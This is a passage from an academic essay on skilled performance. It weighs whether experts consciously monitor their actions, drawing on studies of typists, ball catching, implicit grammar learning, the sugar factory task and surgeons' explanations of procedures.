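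They have a better case in the performing arts, where doing the usual thing without error isn't enough. A dancer who performs a piece the same way every day may lose what made it worth watching. Roger Chaffin and Topher Logan found that concert soloists prepare landmarks in a piece to watch for as they play. Some mark a change of feeling and others a detail of technique, such as a change in bow direction. The landmarks let a soloist adapt to the audience and find her place again if her memory fails. She can leave most of the notes to habit and still monitor the performance.

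### Deliberate practice

Automaticity may also stop people from getting better. The psychologist Anders Ericsson studied deliberate practice, training that is highly relevant to performance, takes a lot of effort and isn't much fun. The learner aims just beyond what she can do, concentrates fully, analyses the feedback and repeats the action with refinements. She needs detailed awareness of her own performance, since she can't refine an action if she has no idea how she is doing it. Ericsson thinks experts try to counteract automaticity, because people who let a skill run by itself risk what he calls "arrested development". Most drivers, for example, learn to drive well enough, stop working at it and may be no better twenty years later.

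Practice can also make a fault automatic. In *Considering the role of cognitive control in expert performance*, Toner and colleagues describe an Olympic javelin thrower whose technique had deteriorated, possibly because he was still worried about old injuries. Researchers had him throw from both his old, correct position and his current, faulty one to make him conscious of the difference. He regained his earlier distances, and measurements of his movements two years later showed that he had kept the better technique. He was only one athlete and might have recovered anyway, but his recovery is what Ericsson would expect from training that made him think about a movement he had stopped thinking about years before.

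### How well the replies succeed

Bergamin (2016), in *Being-in-the-flow*, would say that much of this thinking happens between small actions, and he is right about many of the examples from golf. Suppose a golfer is 155 yards from the flag, which stands five yards from the back of a green with a steep drop behind it. She usually hits a nine-iron 150 yards and an eight-iron 160. Toner and colleagues think she would be sensible to take the nine-iron and accept finishing a little short. She finishes this careful reasoning before she swings.

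The reply doesn't work for Denise or the chess players, because their skilled action is deciding what to do, and no separate movement follows that needs protecting from thought. Elite freeskiers are also a problem for it, because they say they monitor their rotation in mid-air to judge whether to adjust the trick. Bergamin could say that they do this without concepts, but he would then agree with Montero that experts monitor their movements, while disagreeing with her about what counts as thought.

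Both sides also cite Tiger Woods, who changed his swing when he was the top-ranked golfer in the world, played badly for a time and then started winning again. Bergamin thinks Woods was a beginner at the new swing and played badly because he had to think about it. Montero thinks he simply hadn't mastered it yet. Both explanations predict a slump followed by a recovery, so his results don't show which is right.

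Another reply is that experts' reports may be reconstructions. O'Grady argues that even the performer cannot check whether she is remembering and describing her experience correctly. Montero's rule, which Holt quotes, is to accept such reports as evidence unless there is good reason to question them. Sometimes there is, as with the chess players who said they were looking for a better checkmate but were mostly looking at the one they already had. When Marshall asked Montero why she became a philosopher, she said it was hard to tell her true reasons from stories invented to make her look good. Denise might have the same difficulty explaining why she called the delivery team.

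But O'Grady goes too far when she concludes that Montero's project cannot get started. Researchers can compare what people say with where they look, or ask them to speak during the task. Her doubts also apply to experts who say they weren't thinking at all. O'Grady's reply weakens the part of Montero's case that rests on a dancer's memory of her performance much more than the part that rests on Montero's recordings of players thinking aloud.

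The evidence about deliberate practice has a simpler problem, which is that monitoring in practice doesn't show monitoring in performance. A golfer can study her swing all winter and then put it out of her mind in the tournament. Toner and colleagues answer that she has to stay aware of her movements in competition, or she won't notice when a habit goes wrong. But someone else may notice for her. When Rory McIlroy was in a slump, his coach showed him how his inefficient movement differed from a better one, and within weeks he won a major championship by eight strokes. So although Ericsson's work is good evidence that experts need to watch themselves to improve, it is almost no evidence that they do so while performing.

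Montero and her colleagues need evidence from competition for that, and they have a little. Hanin and Hanina studied an elite 200-metre runner who described what he focused on during a race of about 20 seconds. He said he focused on accelerating as he left the blocks, then on entering the curve smoothly, and on the straight on "re-starting" his engine and increasing his effort. This is one athlete's account of his own mind.

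## The view that control is divided between levels

On a third view of skill, most experts consciously set a strategy and adjust it to the circumstances, while automatic processes carry out the movement. The 200-metre runner is an example. He chose what to do on each part of the track but didn't report choosing where to put his feet. Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016), in *Cognition in Skilled Action*, argue that cognitive control, which is flexible and also used in reasoning, contributes to almost all skilled action. They call skilled control "meshed" because cognitive and automatic processes work closely together during a performance.

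### Strategy and movement

In their theory, known as Mesh, Christensen and colleagues accept the classical view that an expert needs less cognitive control than a beginner. But they think the remaining control is important, mostly concerns strategy, and increases with difficulty. On a flat four-foot putt, our golfer has almost nothing to decide. If a putt of the same length runs across a slope, she has to choose between a firm putt on a straighter line and a gentle one that curves more.

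This would explain why a second task often leaves an expert's performance intact. An easy putt needs little strategic control, so counting backwards takes away little that the golfer was using. Counting should harm performance more on a difficult putt, which there would be no reason to expect if the whole putt were automatic.

The need for conscious control should also vary between sports. Christensen and Bicknell (2022), in *Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning*, compare high jumping with competitive bouldering. A single technique has dominated high jumping since the late 1960s, while boulderers get four minutes to study an unfamiliar wall and sometimes find solutions that the route setters didn't foresee. A climber has more to work out than a high jumper of the same standard, which may be why Montero and her opponents could both find convincing examples.

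To explain how thinking can guide a fast action, Christensen and Bicknell propose that skilled people have causal control models, which represent how the parts of an action affect one another. A rider's model of braking includes her speed, the grip of her tyres, how hard she brakes and how much she needs to slow down. If she sees wet roots ahead, she can infer that her tyres will grip less and that she should brake earlier and more gently. Tsay and colleagues doubted that stored pairs of situation and response could account for an expert's flexibility. A causal model could account for it because the model also applies to combinations of conditions the rider has never met.

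Christensen tried this out on himself. He had several years' experience of mountain biking but a beginner's technique. He changed both his technique and his bike while Bicknell, a very experienced rider, taught him, and he coped with the changes fairly fluently. They argue that automatic learning is too slow to explain this, and that cognitive control as the classical theories describe it is too slow and clumsy. Since he was one rider, still learning, and an author of the theory, the study illustrates Mesh more than it tests it. He also understood an important technique and believed he was using it, until Bicknell noticed that he wasn't. So a person can consciously control an action and still be wrong about how he is carrying it out.

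Very fast skills are harder for the theory. Gallagher and Varga (2020), in *Meshed Architecture of Performance as a Model of Situated Cognition*, discuss a batter who faces a ball travelling at 140 kilometres an hour and has to hit it to a part of the field that suits the state of the game. They also quote the Sri Lankan cricketer Kumar Sangakkara, who said a batter has to be "mindless" and let his body do the work. At that speed, the ball reaches the batter in about half a second, which leaves him no time to deliberate. But he could decide beforehand where to hit the ball and leave the stroke to his body. Sangakkara would then be right about the stroke, and Christensen and colleagues about the plan. So a shot that suits the game doesn't show that the batter was thinking about the game as he hit it.

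### Bermúdez on attention

Bermúdez, in *Do we reflect while performing skillful actions?*, makes the stronger claim that top-down control of attention is part of every skilled action. Control is top-down when the person's goal, rather than whatever is most noticeable, determines what she attends to.

Bermúdez starts from the fact that a skilled action combines many automatic routines. Each routine responds to something in the situation, and the response that comes most readily may be the wrong one for the person's goal. Something therefore has to coordinate the routines and keep distractions from taking over. He argues that a representation of the goal does this by directing attention, and that it must stay active throughout the performance. Keeping it active takes working memory and effort, so he concludes that this part of a skill can never become automatic.

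Everyday slips show what happens when people stop keeping their goal in mind. Bermúdez imagines leaving the office to drive to a candy store and ending up at home, much like Logan's driver who missed the restaurant. Bermúdez thinks an athlete can fail in the same way when a shouting crowd or her own worries make her lose track of what she was trying to do. She can still carry out her routines, but without the goal nothing coordinates them.

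Bermúdez calls this control of attention "reflection", a word that makes his claim sound more demanding than it is. The person can represent the goal as a detailed plan, but also as a picture or a motor representation that they couldn't put into words. A golfer who keeps her attention on the hole is reflecting in this sense, even if she has no thought she could report. Bergamin, who describes a jazz pianist as wholly absorbed in his playing, might accept most of this.

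The word "every" is harder to defend. The man who forgot the candy store drove skilfully all the way home. Bermúdez could reply that some smaller goal, such as staying in his lane, still directed the man's attention. But if any smaller goal counts, it is hard to describe a skilled action that would contradict the claim. Bermúdez's argument works best for long performances, in which many routines could take over at the wrong moment. A short putt takes only a second or two, so there is less time for that to happen.

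### How the brain predicts a movement

Dividing control in this way can make the lower level seem unintelligent. In a passage quoted in *Skilled bodily capacities* (2019), the philosopher Ellen Fridland rejects theories that locate the intelligence of a skill in the person's intentions and treat motor control as a brute causal process. She argues that motor control improves by building models of the actions a person performs. Gallagher and Varga similarly argue that control doesn't come only from the top, because bodily processes have some of their own.

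One such model in research on motor control is the forward model, a process in the brain that predicts the sensory result of the brain's own command. Prediction is useful because signals from the eyes and limbs arrive late. If a hand is moving at one metre per second and the signals take a tenth of a second, the hand is already ten centimetres beyond the position they indicate.

A simple forward model for a reach is

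*ŷ* = *x* + *ĝu*.

Here *x* is the hand's starting position, *u* is the size of the command, and *ĝ* is the brain's estimate of how far one unit of command moves the hand. The result, *ŷ*, is the position that the senses should indicate if the estimate is right. When the actual signal *y* arrives, the prediction error is

*e* = *y* − *ŷ*.

Suppose a woman in a heavy coat reaches for a cup 40 centimetres away. Her brain estimates that one unit of command moves her hand one centimetre, but the sleeve reduces this to 0.9. For the first half of the reach, her brain sends 20 units and predicts that her hand will move 20 centimetres. It moves only 18, so the error is 18 − 20, or −2 centimetres.

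If her brain ignored the error and sent the other 20 units as planned, her hand would stop at 36 centimetres, four short of the cup. If it corrected only its estimate of her hand's position, it would send 22 units for the remaining 22 centimetres. The sleeve would reduce that movement to 19.8 centimetres, and her hand would stop at 37.8. If her brain also lowered *ĝ* to 18/20, or 0.9, it would send 22/0.9 units, about 24.4, and she would reach the cup.

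A real arm is far more complicated, and a real brain corrects continuously instead of once at the halfway point. The senses are also imprecise, so the brain gets a better estimate by combining their signals with its prediction. If it gave both equal weight, it would estimate the hand's position as 20 + ½ × (−2), or 19 centimetres.

The woman would probably notice none of this. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie thinks that motor control affects a person's experience only when the prediction is badly wrong. *The Sense of Agency and Its Role in Strategic Control*, by Christensen, Bicknell and colleagues, discusses her theory, which builds on an earlier proposal that people experience a movement as their own when its outcome matches the prediction, and otherwise attribute it to an outside cause.

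Christensen, Bicknell and their co-authors think that experts are aware of more than whether the results of their actions match their expectations. Their example is Bicknell's ride on an unfamiliar bike down an obstacle called Croc's Teeth. Within about seven metres, she judged that the brakes were powerful, the suspension was smooth and the bike's shape made it stable. She couldn't have learned this from a mismatch alone, since a bike that goes faster than expected may have weak brakes or may be on a steeper slope than it seemed. Her field notes describe only one rider, but the paper also cites an experiment by van der Wel and colleagues in which people's sense of agency increased as they got better at a new movement task. Practice may therefore make people more aware of the results of their actions while they pay less attention to the movements.

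Forward models also show that a person who can't describe her own movements may still have an accurate model of them. An explicit self-model is a description of oneself that one can state or reason with, and the golfer's explicit model of her stroke is poor. An implicit self-model is an internal predictor of one's own body or behaviour that guides action but cannot be stated. The woman's *ĝ* is a small part of such a model, and when it was wrong by a tenth, her uncorrected reach missed the cup by four centimetres. If the golfer's stroke depends on prediction in the same way, her skill requires an accurate implicit self-model.

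Some theories of skill that Christensen and Bicknell list rely on feedback alone: the person keeps reducing the difference between where things are and where they should be, as a thermostat does with temperature. This can work well without a predictor when the movement is slow enough for feedback to arrive in time. In *Embodied Skillful Performance*, Hipolito, Baltieri and colleagues (2020) object more broadly that current models of motor control treat skill as carrying out explicit motor instructions, when skilled people seem to act without consulting any such knowledge. But instructions can be explicit in a computational model without the person being able to state them, so how skilled action looks doesn't settle whether these models are right.

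An accurate forward model also covers only part of what someone might want to know about herself. It predicts what her arm will do after a given command, but it doesn't represent how her brain chose that command. She could therefore have an excellent implicit model of her body without having any model of how her brain works.

### What typists believe and what their fingers do

Typing is useful for comparing what people consciously notice with what their bodies respond to. Stafford (2014) points out that typing doesn't fit the usual contrast between automatic and controlled processes, since it is fast and takes little effort but is also flexible and directed at a goal. Gordon Logan, who proposed the instance theory, and Matthew Crump explain this by dividing typing into two loops. An outer loop turns ideas into words and passes them one at a time to an inner loop, which turns each word into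 keystrokes. The outer loop has no access to how the inner loop does this.

If the loops are separate, each might detect errors in its own way. Logan and Crump tested this in *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists* (2010). They asked skilled typists to type single words and secretly changed some of what appeared on the screen. Sometimes the computer inserted an error into a correctly typed word, and sometimes it corrected an error the typist had made.

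They ran three experiments. In the first, they asked typists about their performance at the end of the session. In the second, typists judged each word immediately after typing it. In the third, Logan and Crump told the typists that the computer might insert or correct errors, and asked them to say who was responsible. The main pattern was this:

| What the typist did | What the screen showed | What typists tended to say | What their typing did next |
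|---|---|---|---|
| Typed the word correctly | The correct word | They had typed it correctly | Kept its speed |
| Made an error | The error | They had made an error | Slowed |
| Typed the word correctly | An error inserted by the computer | They had made an error | Kept its speed |
| Made an error | The correct word, after the computer's correction | They had typed it correctly | Slowed |

Typists' reports matched the screen, but their speed depended on what they had actually typed. Even in the third experiment, they often took the blame for errors the computer had inserted and the credit for its corrections. Logan and Crump concluded that typists have two ways of detecting errors, one based on the screen and the other on the keystrokes.

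The typists had good reason to trust the screen, since on an ordinary computer it reliably shows which keys someone has pressed. The experiment shows that when the screen was misleading, information about the real error still affected their typing but often didn't correct their beliefs. A typist who seems not to monitor her fingers may therefore be monitoring them without knowing it.

It is less clear how the inner loop detects an error. It might predict how each keystroke should feel and detect a mismatch, as a forward model would. It might instead detect that two keys were competing for the same keystroke, which wouldn't require a model of the typist's hands. Or whatever caused the slip, such as a moment's uncertainty about the spelling, might also have slowed the next letters. That would explain the slowing without any error detection, and it would also explain why typists didn't slow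 after inserted errors, since they had typed those letters correctly.

### What typists know about the keyboard

Typists' explicit knowledge of where the keys are is also much worse than their typing suggests. Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues tested this in *What skilled typists don’t know about the QWERTY keyboard* (2013; in print 2014). Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013) reports that the 100 participants, who were students and local residents, typed an average of 72 words a minute, or about six keystrokes a second, with 94% accuracy. They then had 80 seconds to write the letters in their places on a drawing of a blank keyboard. On average, they placed 15 of the 26 correctly.

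That is a poor score for people who find the keys so reliably, but it is far better than filling in the letters at random, which would get about one right on average. In another experiment, the researchers asked about one key at a time, and accuracy rose to 79%. So the typists had some explicit knowledge of the keyboard, but it was slower to use and less accurate than the knowledge that guided their fingers.

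The researchers expected this gap but were more surprised by a further experiment, in which 24 skilled typists learned to type on a Dvorak keyboard, which has the letters in different places. After about two hours with the new layout, they could place 17 letters on a blank Dvorak keyboard, which was no better than they did with the layout they had used for years. According to the classical theories, they should have known the new layout better, since explicit knowledge fades only with practice. Logan's explanation is that typists can't report the layout because they never consciously learned it.

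This is good evidence that a typist can learn to find keys without memorising the keyboard. It is weaker evidence about beginners in general, because the participants could already type and may have learned the new layout differently from someone who had never used a keyboard. Teaching may also matter. Logan recalled that memorising the keyboard was one of the first assignments in his typing class, so a study of people taught that way might have found that their knowledge of the layout had faded.

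The result is compatible with Christensen and Bicknell's claim that automatic learning usually refines movements that the learner first made intentionally. A learner can intend to press K, look for it and press it without ever trying to remember where it is. She needs an intention to start the movement, but not an explicit map of the keyboard.

She may not need an implicit map either. In other experiments, Logan, Crump and their colleagues found that typists were bad at judging the distances and angles between keys, and that they made many more errors when they couldn't feel the keys properly. These results suggest that their typing relies on many small pieces of knowledge, such as how to get from T to H, together with the feel of the keyboard. So a skilled person's implicit model may be accurate only for the movements she has practised, and only while she gets the usual feedback.

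### What the divided view predicts

If control is divided, the harm from monitoring should depend on which level a person monitors. An expert should get worse if she attends to parts of a movement that normally run automatically, or if she takes her attention off the goal. The strongest version of the advice not to think implies that attending to the goal would also harm her. Montero expects neither attention to the movement nor attention to the goal to harm experts in general. The explicit monitoring account also implies that attending to the automatic parts of a movement does harm, but it gives no reason to think that an expert needs to attend to her strategy.

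Experiments that direct attention to different levels can test this prediction, but only if researchers can identify the levels in advance. Bermúdez separates them using the philosopher David Papineau's idea of a basic action, which is something a person can decide to do without having to decide to do anything else. For an expert golfer, rolling the ball towards a chosen spot may be a basic action, and keeping her wrists firm is only a component of it. For a beginner, keeping the wrists firm may be a basic action, so attending to it should harm her performance less.

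Christensen and Bicknell divide control differently. They think intentional control rests on the ability to adjust features of a movement, such as its direction, speed and force. On their view, thinking about how hard to hit the ball as she swings can be a normal part of the golfer's skilled control. Bermúdez thinks that worrying about such details just before acting is what disrupts automatic control. If a defender of divided control could call force "strategy" when attending to it helped and "movement" when it hurt, no result would count against the view. To test it, researchers would have to classify wrists, force and line as strategy or movement before the golfers putted, and then compare what happened when the same golfers attended to each.

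## How much skilled people know about how they do it

The skilled typists who did badly with a blank keyboard did better when researchers asked them about one key at a time. Someone who can't explain her skill may lack the knowledge, or she may have it but need a better question. Psychologists call knowledge implicit if it controls what a person does but she can't report it. Ordinary skills seem to involve a lot of implicit knowledge, as Polanyi thought, but some psychologists deny that anyone has ever demonstrated it.

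### Judging strings of letters

In 1967, the psychologist Arthur Reber showed people strings of letters that followed an artificial grammar, a set of rules for which letter can come next. The grammar below is invented and simpler than his, but works the same way. The writer starts at point 1 and adds one letter with each move.

| At point | The writer can add | And then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | Goes to point 2 |
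| 1 | V | Goes to point 3 |
| 2 | T | Stays at point 2 |
| 2 | X | Goes to point 4 |
| 3 | X | Stays at point 3 |
| 3 | R | Goes to point 4 |
| 4 | M or R | Stops |

The strings MXR, MTTXM and VXXRM fit this grammar. MTVXR doesn't, because after M and T the writer is still at point 2, where V isn't allowed.

In a typical experiment, people memorise some grammatical strings and then judge whether new strings are grammatical. Reber found that people could tell grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones even though they couldn't state the rules. He concluded that they had absorbed the structure of the grammar unconsciously.

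But they may have learned only which pairs of letters occur. The string MTXXR is ungrammatical, because after M, T and X the writer is at point 4 and can't add another X. Yet MT, TX, XX and XR all occur in the grammatical strings above. Someone who had learned only the pairs would reject MTVXR, since TV never occurs, but would accept MTXXR, while someone who had learned the grammar would reject both.

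Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, found that people were extremely poor, though better than chance, at judging letter strings made of valid pairs in the wrong places. In another experiment, people who had studied only a list of pairs judged new strings no differently from people who had studied whole strings. In a third, people's recognition of the pairs was enough to account for how well they judged the strings. *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge* adds that people who had seen only pairs also produced a pattern of correlations that Reber and a colleague had taken as a sign of abstract knowledge.

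What people could report also depended on how they were asked. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, found that the rules people gave in their own words couldn't account for their judgements, but their assessments of isolated parts of strings could. Their failure to state the grammar is therefore weak evidence that it guided them unconsciously, because they may never have learned it, and they could report much of what they had learned when asked directly.

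These results don't show that people knew what they were doing at the time. *Implicit knowledge and motor skill* (Reed, McLeod and Dienes, 2010) cites later experiments in which people judged strings reliably even when they thought they were guessing, or when they would rather have bet on a random process than on their own answers. Someone might recognise a pair of letters if asked and still not realise that it had made a string look right. But Reed and his co-authors accept that people in these experiments know what sort of information is relevant. They cite *A case of syntactical learning and judgment* (Dulany, Carlson and Dewey, 1984), a study of 50 learners and 15 controls, as evidence that people can largely identify the relevant pairs and repetitions if forced to answer.

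### Running a sugar factory

Judging strings takes an hour or so to learn and involves no action. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, used tasks in which people had to control a simulated system. In the best known, the participant manages a sugar factory and tries to keep its output at a target by changing the number of workers. The rule is

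output = 2 × workforce − previous output,

with output in thousands of tons and the workforce in hundreds. The computer also adds a small random variation.

Suppose the target is 9,000 tons and the factory has just produced 7,000. If the manager employs 800 people, output will be 16 − 7 = 9 thousand tons, which is on target. If she then keeps the workforce at 800, output will fall back to 16 − 9 = 7 thousand tons. To stay on target, she has to hire another hundred people even though output has just reached it.

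Practice made people significantly better at controlling the systems but no better at answering written questions about them afterwards. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only if they also had to talk while they worked. People could apparently gain either kind of knowledge without the other. Some studies found that people who controlled the systems better gave worse answers, which researchers took as a sign of two opposed ways of learning.

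Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative correlations between control performance and verbalizable knowledge*, offered a simpler explanation. A good manager soon reaches the target and stays near it, so she sees fewer of the factory's possible situations than a bad manager, who swings between extremes. The bad manager then has an advantage on a questionnaire that asks about all sorts of situations. Their experiments supported this, since good managers had seen fewer changes of state, and people who had seen more gave better answers. Berry, who had also helped to produce the original finding, thus contributed to one of the best criticisms of how people had used it.

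The explanation works less well for the original result. Even a good manager sees some new situations as she practises, so her answers should have improved a little. She may instead have been remembering particular successes, as in Logan's theory. If she recalls that 800 workers gave the right output after 7,000 tons, she can choose 800 the next time output is 7,000 tons, without knowing the rule. A fair questionnaire would ask her about that case, and a correct answer would show that she could report what she knew, though her knowledge was limited.

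### Catching a ball

In the grammar and factory tasks, it is hard to know what people learned, and so what to ask them. Reed and his co-authors avoided much of this problem by studying how people catch a ball thrown straight towards them. Researchers broadly agree on what information people use to do this, and most people have been using it since childhood.

The information is the angle of the catcher's gaze as she watches the ball. Suppose someone eight metres away throws a ball at 45 degrees from the height of her eyes, and it is going to hit her in the eye. Ignoring air resistance, a quarter of the way through its flight the ball is 1.5 metres above her eyes and six metres away, so she has to look up at about 14 degrees. Three-quarters of the way through, it is at the same height but only two metres away, so she has to look up at about 37 degrees. Her gaze keeps rising even while the ball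 is falling.

This holds for other throws that reach the eyes. Let *v* be the ball's horizontal speed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *T* the length of the flight. After *t* seconds, the ball is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) above her eyes and *v*(*T* − *t*) away from her. The tangent of her angle of gaze, *α*, is the first quantity divided by the second, so *T* − *t* cancels out:

tan *α* = *gt*/2*v*.

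The tangent grows at a constant rate, so the angle itself grows more and more slowly. If the ball is going to land in front of her, the angle rises and then falls. If it is going over her head, the angle rises faster and faster towards the end.

A fielder can reach the ball by running so that her gaze keeps rising at a decreasing rate. When running forward, she speeds up if her gaze starts to drop and slows down if its rise starts to accelerate. She doesn't have to work out where the ball will land. The theory that people do this explains 99% of the variance in the data on how they run.

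Reed and colleagues first asked 18 people, all of whom considered themselves above average at ball games, how they would know whether to move forward or back to catch a ball. Only one, a graduate student in physics, mentioned the angle of gaze, and he reasoned it out on the spot and got the details wrong. Some of the others said they used "experience" but couldn't say what it had taught them. The rest said they used the highest point of the ball's flight, for instance by running forward if it was nearer the thrower. They can't be doing this, because fielders start running the right way before the ball reaches that point, and someone directly in its path can't see when it is at its highest.

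In the second experiment, the researchers explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked how it would change for five kinds of throw. The students did well on balls that fell short, went over their heads, or were caught low or high. For a ball caught at eye level, they averaged only 28%. Most said that their gaze would go up and then down. They were just as confident about this as about their correct answers, and the better ball players scored no higher. The three judges who scored the descriptions agreed only weakly (0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the 28% figure is uncertain.

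In the third experiment, nine students chose from a list of seven descriptions instead of giving their own. They first chose after imagining the throws, and scored 44% for the eye-level catch. Each then faced 20 real throws from eight metres, concentrating on how their gaze moved, and chose again straight after every throw. They scored 53% on eye-level catches. A video camera recorded the ball and their eyes, so the researchers could compare each answer with what had happened. On the catch nearest to eye level, every student's gaze had risen throughout at a decreasing rate. One student chose that description. Six said their gaze had risen and then stayed constant, and two said it had dropped sharply at the last moment.

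The two who thought their gaze had dropped were wrong about something that had happened a second earlier. The six who said "constant" were closer, since the rise does slow down, and they may not have been able to consciously detect the last part of it. Reed and his co-authors reply that people must be able to detect changes in the angle even above 50 degrees, because they use them to control their running. But this shows only that the brain can use the changes, not that people can consciously detect them.

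Shanks and Newell, in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from this study. They say it reveals "surprisingly rich and accurate information" about the cues people use. This is true of four of the five throws. For example, people know that their gaze will fall if the ball is going to land in front of them, and a falling gaze is the signal that should make them run forward.

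Reed and his co-authors think even the correct answers were partly luck. People seem to imagine the flight from the side, where the ball goes up and then down, and assume that their eyes do the same. This gives the right answer when the ball falls short and the wrong one when it reaches their eyes, and it would explain why they were equally confident in both. If people had real access to how they catch, they should have been surest about the answers they got right, so the side-view explanation fits the results better. The wrong answer is also a serious mistake, because a fielder who ran so that her gaze went up and then down would never catch the ball.

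### What a fair test requires

In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) argue that many famous demonstrations of unconscious influence come from asking participants poor questions. They set four criteria for a fair test of awareness, building on an earlier proposal by Shanks and Mark St. John. Reed and his co-authors had designed their third experiment to meet that earlier proposal.

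| Criterion | What it requires | The third ball-catching experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Things that don't affect the behaviour, such as a wish to look good, shouldn't affect the answers | A list of options limits what people can say, but a tempting wrong option could mislead them |
| Relevance | The questions should cover only information that the behaviour depends on | The leading theory says that people use the angle of gaze |
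| Immediacy | The questions should come during the behaviour or as soon as possible after it | Students answered straight after each throw |
| Sensitivity | People should have the best possible chance to retrieve what they know, including the cues they had when they acted | Students had just watched a ball and could recognise an answer, but they could move only one metre |

The grammar experiments fail the relevance criterion most clearly, because asking people about the grammar doesn't reveal whether they relied on pairs of letters or on the similarity of whole strings. Newell and Shanks make the same objection to an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the one furthest to the right. The shoppers denied that position had influenced them and mentioned quality instead. But people usually look from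 left to right, and a shopper may prefer each new pair if it seems no worse than the last. She then ends up with the last pair even though she judged by quality. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views a flat each day from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that person's choice.

So the shoppers' answers could have been true, but nobody asked them whether they were comparing each pair with the one before. Newell and Shanks offer a possible explanation but no evidence that the shoppers knew how they had chosen.

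The objection is weaker against the ball-catching study. Perhaps fielders use some other quantity that changes with the angle of gaze. Reed and his co-authors answer that people conscious of such a quantity could easily have worked out from it whether they were looking up or down. That seems likely, though people do miss easy inferences. A better objection is that the students in the third experiment mostly stood still, and they might notice more about their gaze when they have to run. A stricter test would stop fielders mid-run and ask them about their gaze.

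Shanks and St. John had raised a different objection to examples such as grammar in a person's native language. The brain might store the rules in the strengths of the connections between its neurons, which nobody can report, so they thought the inability to report the rules shouldn't count as evidence of implicit knowledge. Peter McLeod and a colleague produced an artificial neural network that worked this way. They kept the versions that got closest to the ball, and after about 50 generations the network ran so that its angle of gaze rose at a decreasing rate, though nobody had given it that rule. But Reed and his co-authors asked people whether they had been looking up or down, which anyone can report in principle, unlike the strengths of neural connections.

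An unreliable test of awareness can also make people seem less aware than they are. Researchers sometimes ask participants to bet on their own decisions and treat a low bet as a sign that a participant doesn't know why she is right. But someone who hates losing money may bet low on an answer she believes. Emmanouil Konstantinidis and Shanks found that when they removed this problem from a card game, people's bets closely matched their choices.

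### What doctors know about their own judgements

Newell and Shanks also cite evidence about experts. Researchers often fit a statistical model to an expert's decisions to estimate how much weight she gives each piece of information, then ask her what weights she thinks she used. The estimated and stated weights often differ. Among 13 professional stockbrokers choosing stocks, the correlation between the estimated and stated weights was only 0.34.

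Clare Harries and her colleagues used a more sensitive test. They first asked general practitioners whether they would prescribe drugs, such as ones that lower cholesterol, to 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, they showed each doctor 12 bar charts of the weights implied by different doctors' decisions and asked which three were most like the doctor's own. The doctors included the right chart 48% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random.

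So some of the doctors knew more than they could have said unaided. But half failed to put their own chart in the top three, and a doctor who remembered only that she worries about cholesterol could have ruled out several of the other charts. In almost every case in related experiments, the weights implied by people's decisions predicted their further decisions better than the weights they stated.

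The statistical model may cause some of the mismatch between the weights people say they use and those inferred from their decisions. Real patients who are overweight often have high blood pressure too, and a doctor may use either as a sign of risk. If researchers invent patients in whom the two are unrelated, she may still rely on one for some patients and the other for the rest. The model then gives each a moderate weight, though she truthfully says that both are very important. When researchers kept the usual relationships between such facts, people's stated weights agreed better with their decisions.

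### How far the criticism goes

Newell and Shanks find little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. Several critics accept their standards but reject their conclusion. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that poor measures of awareness limit the evidence, but think that Newell and Shanks understate that evidence and overlook reasons to expect that people lack access to some of what guides them. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, point out that someone can know what influences her decisions even if that knowledge was not conscious, or made no difference, when she decided.

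Shanks and Newell concede that people may construct some of their knowledge afterwards and that it is hard to prove that a reported reason was the real one. This is a problem for their criteria, because a question that gives more help is more likely to bring out knowledge a person has, but also more likely to let her work out an answer she didn't have before. The physics student worked out such an answer without any help.

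Their claim is also fairly narrow. They define a decision as choosing among actions by weighing outcomes, and say that a pianist doesn't decide to play each note. By this definition, the golfer decides on her line but probably doesn't decide how her wrists move during the stroke. They do think it's wrong to infer that a practised movement is unconscious just because the performer pays it little attention. But their best evidence is about doctors, gamblers and people predicting outcomes from several clues, so it gives little reason to think that careful questions would reveal how a golfer controls her wrists.

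### Better interviews

Teachers have a practical reason to find out what experts leave unsaid. Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods in which an interviewer takes an expert through a task and asks about the steps, the cues she noticed and the choices she made. Militello's (2026) account of more than 30 years of research describes the use of these methods to study how people make decisions outside the laboratory.

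*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports how much three experts left out when teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed the experts and compared what they said with a list of steps drawn from interviews with three other surgeons. On average, the experts left out 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time.

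The same three experts then took part in cognitive task analysis interviews. They described an average of 20 of the 46 steps unprompted and 31 with prompting. They therefore needed prompting to report about a quarter of the steps, and they still left out a third.

An expert might be able to describe even that third. She may leave out a step because she does it differently, thinks it obvious or has just shown it to the students. But the list contains only steps that the other three surgeons described, so it lacks any step that no surgeon can describe. We therefore can't tell from the study how much of the skill nobody can put into words.

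The missing decisions fit poorly with a simple version of the divided view of control. If experts consciously make the strategic choices and leave the movements to run automatically, they should mention their decisions more readily than their actions, but these teachers did the reverse. The list included only five decisions, though, and a surgeon who makes a choice consciously may still forget to tell students that there was one to make.

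In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh, Yates and colleagues (2012) compared ways of getting surgeons to describe how to insert a shunt into the femoral artery, the main artery of the thigh. Some described it from memory and some during a simulation of the procedure. Cognitive task analysis, in which an interviewer questions the expert, produced descriptions about 70% more complete. This suggests that the surgeons needed questions as well as the reminders a simulation provides.

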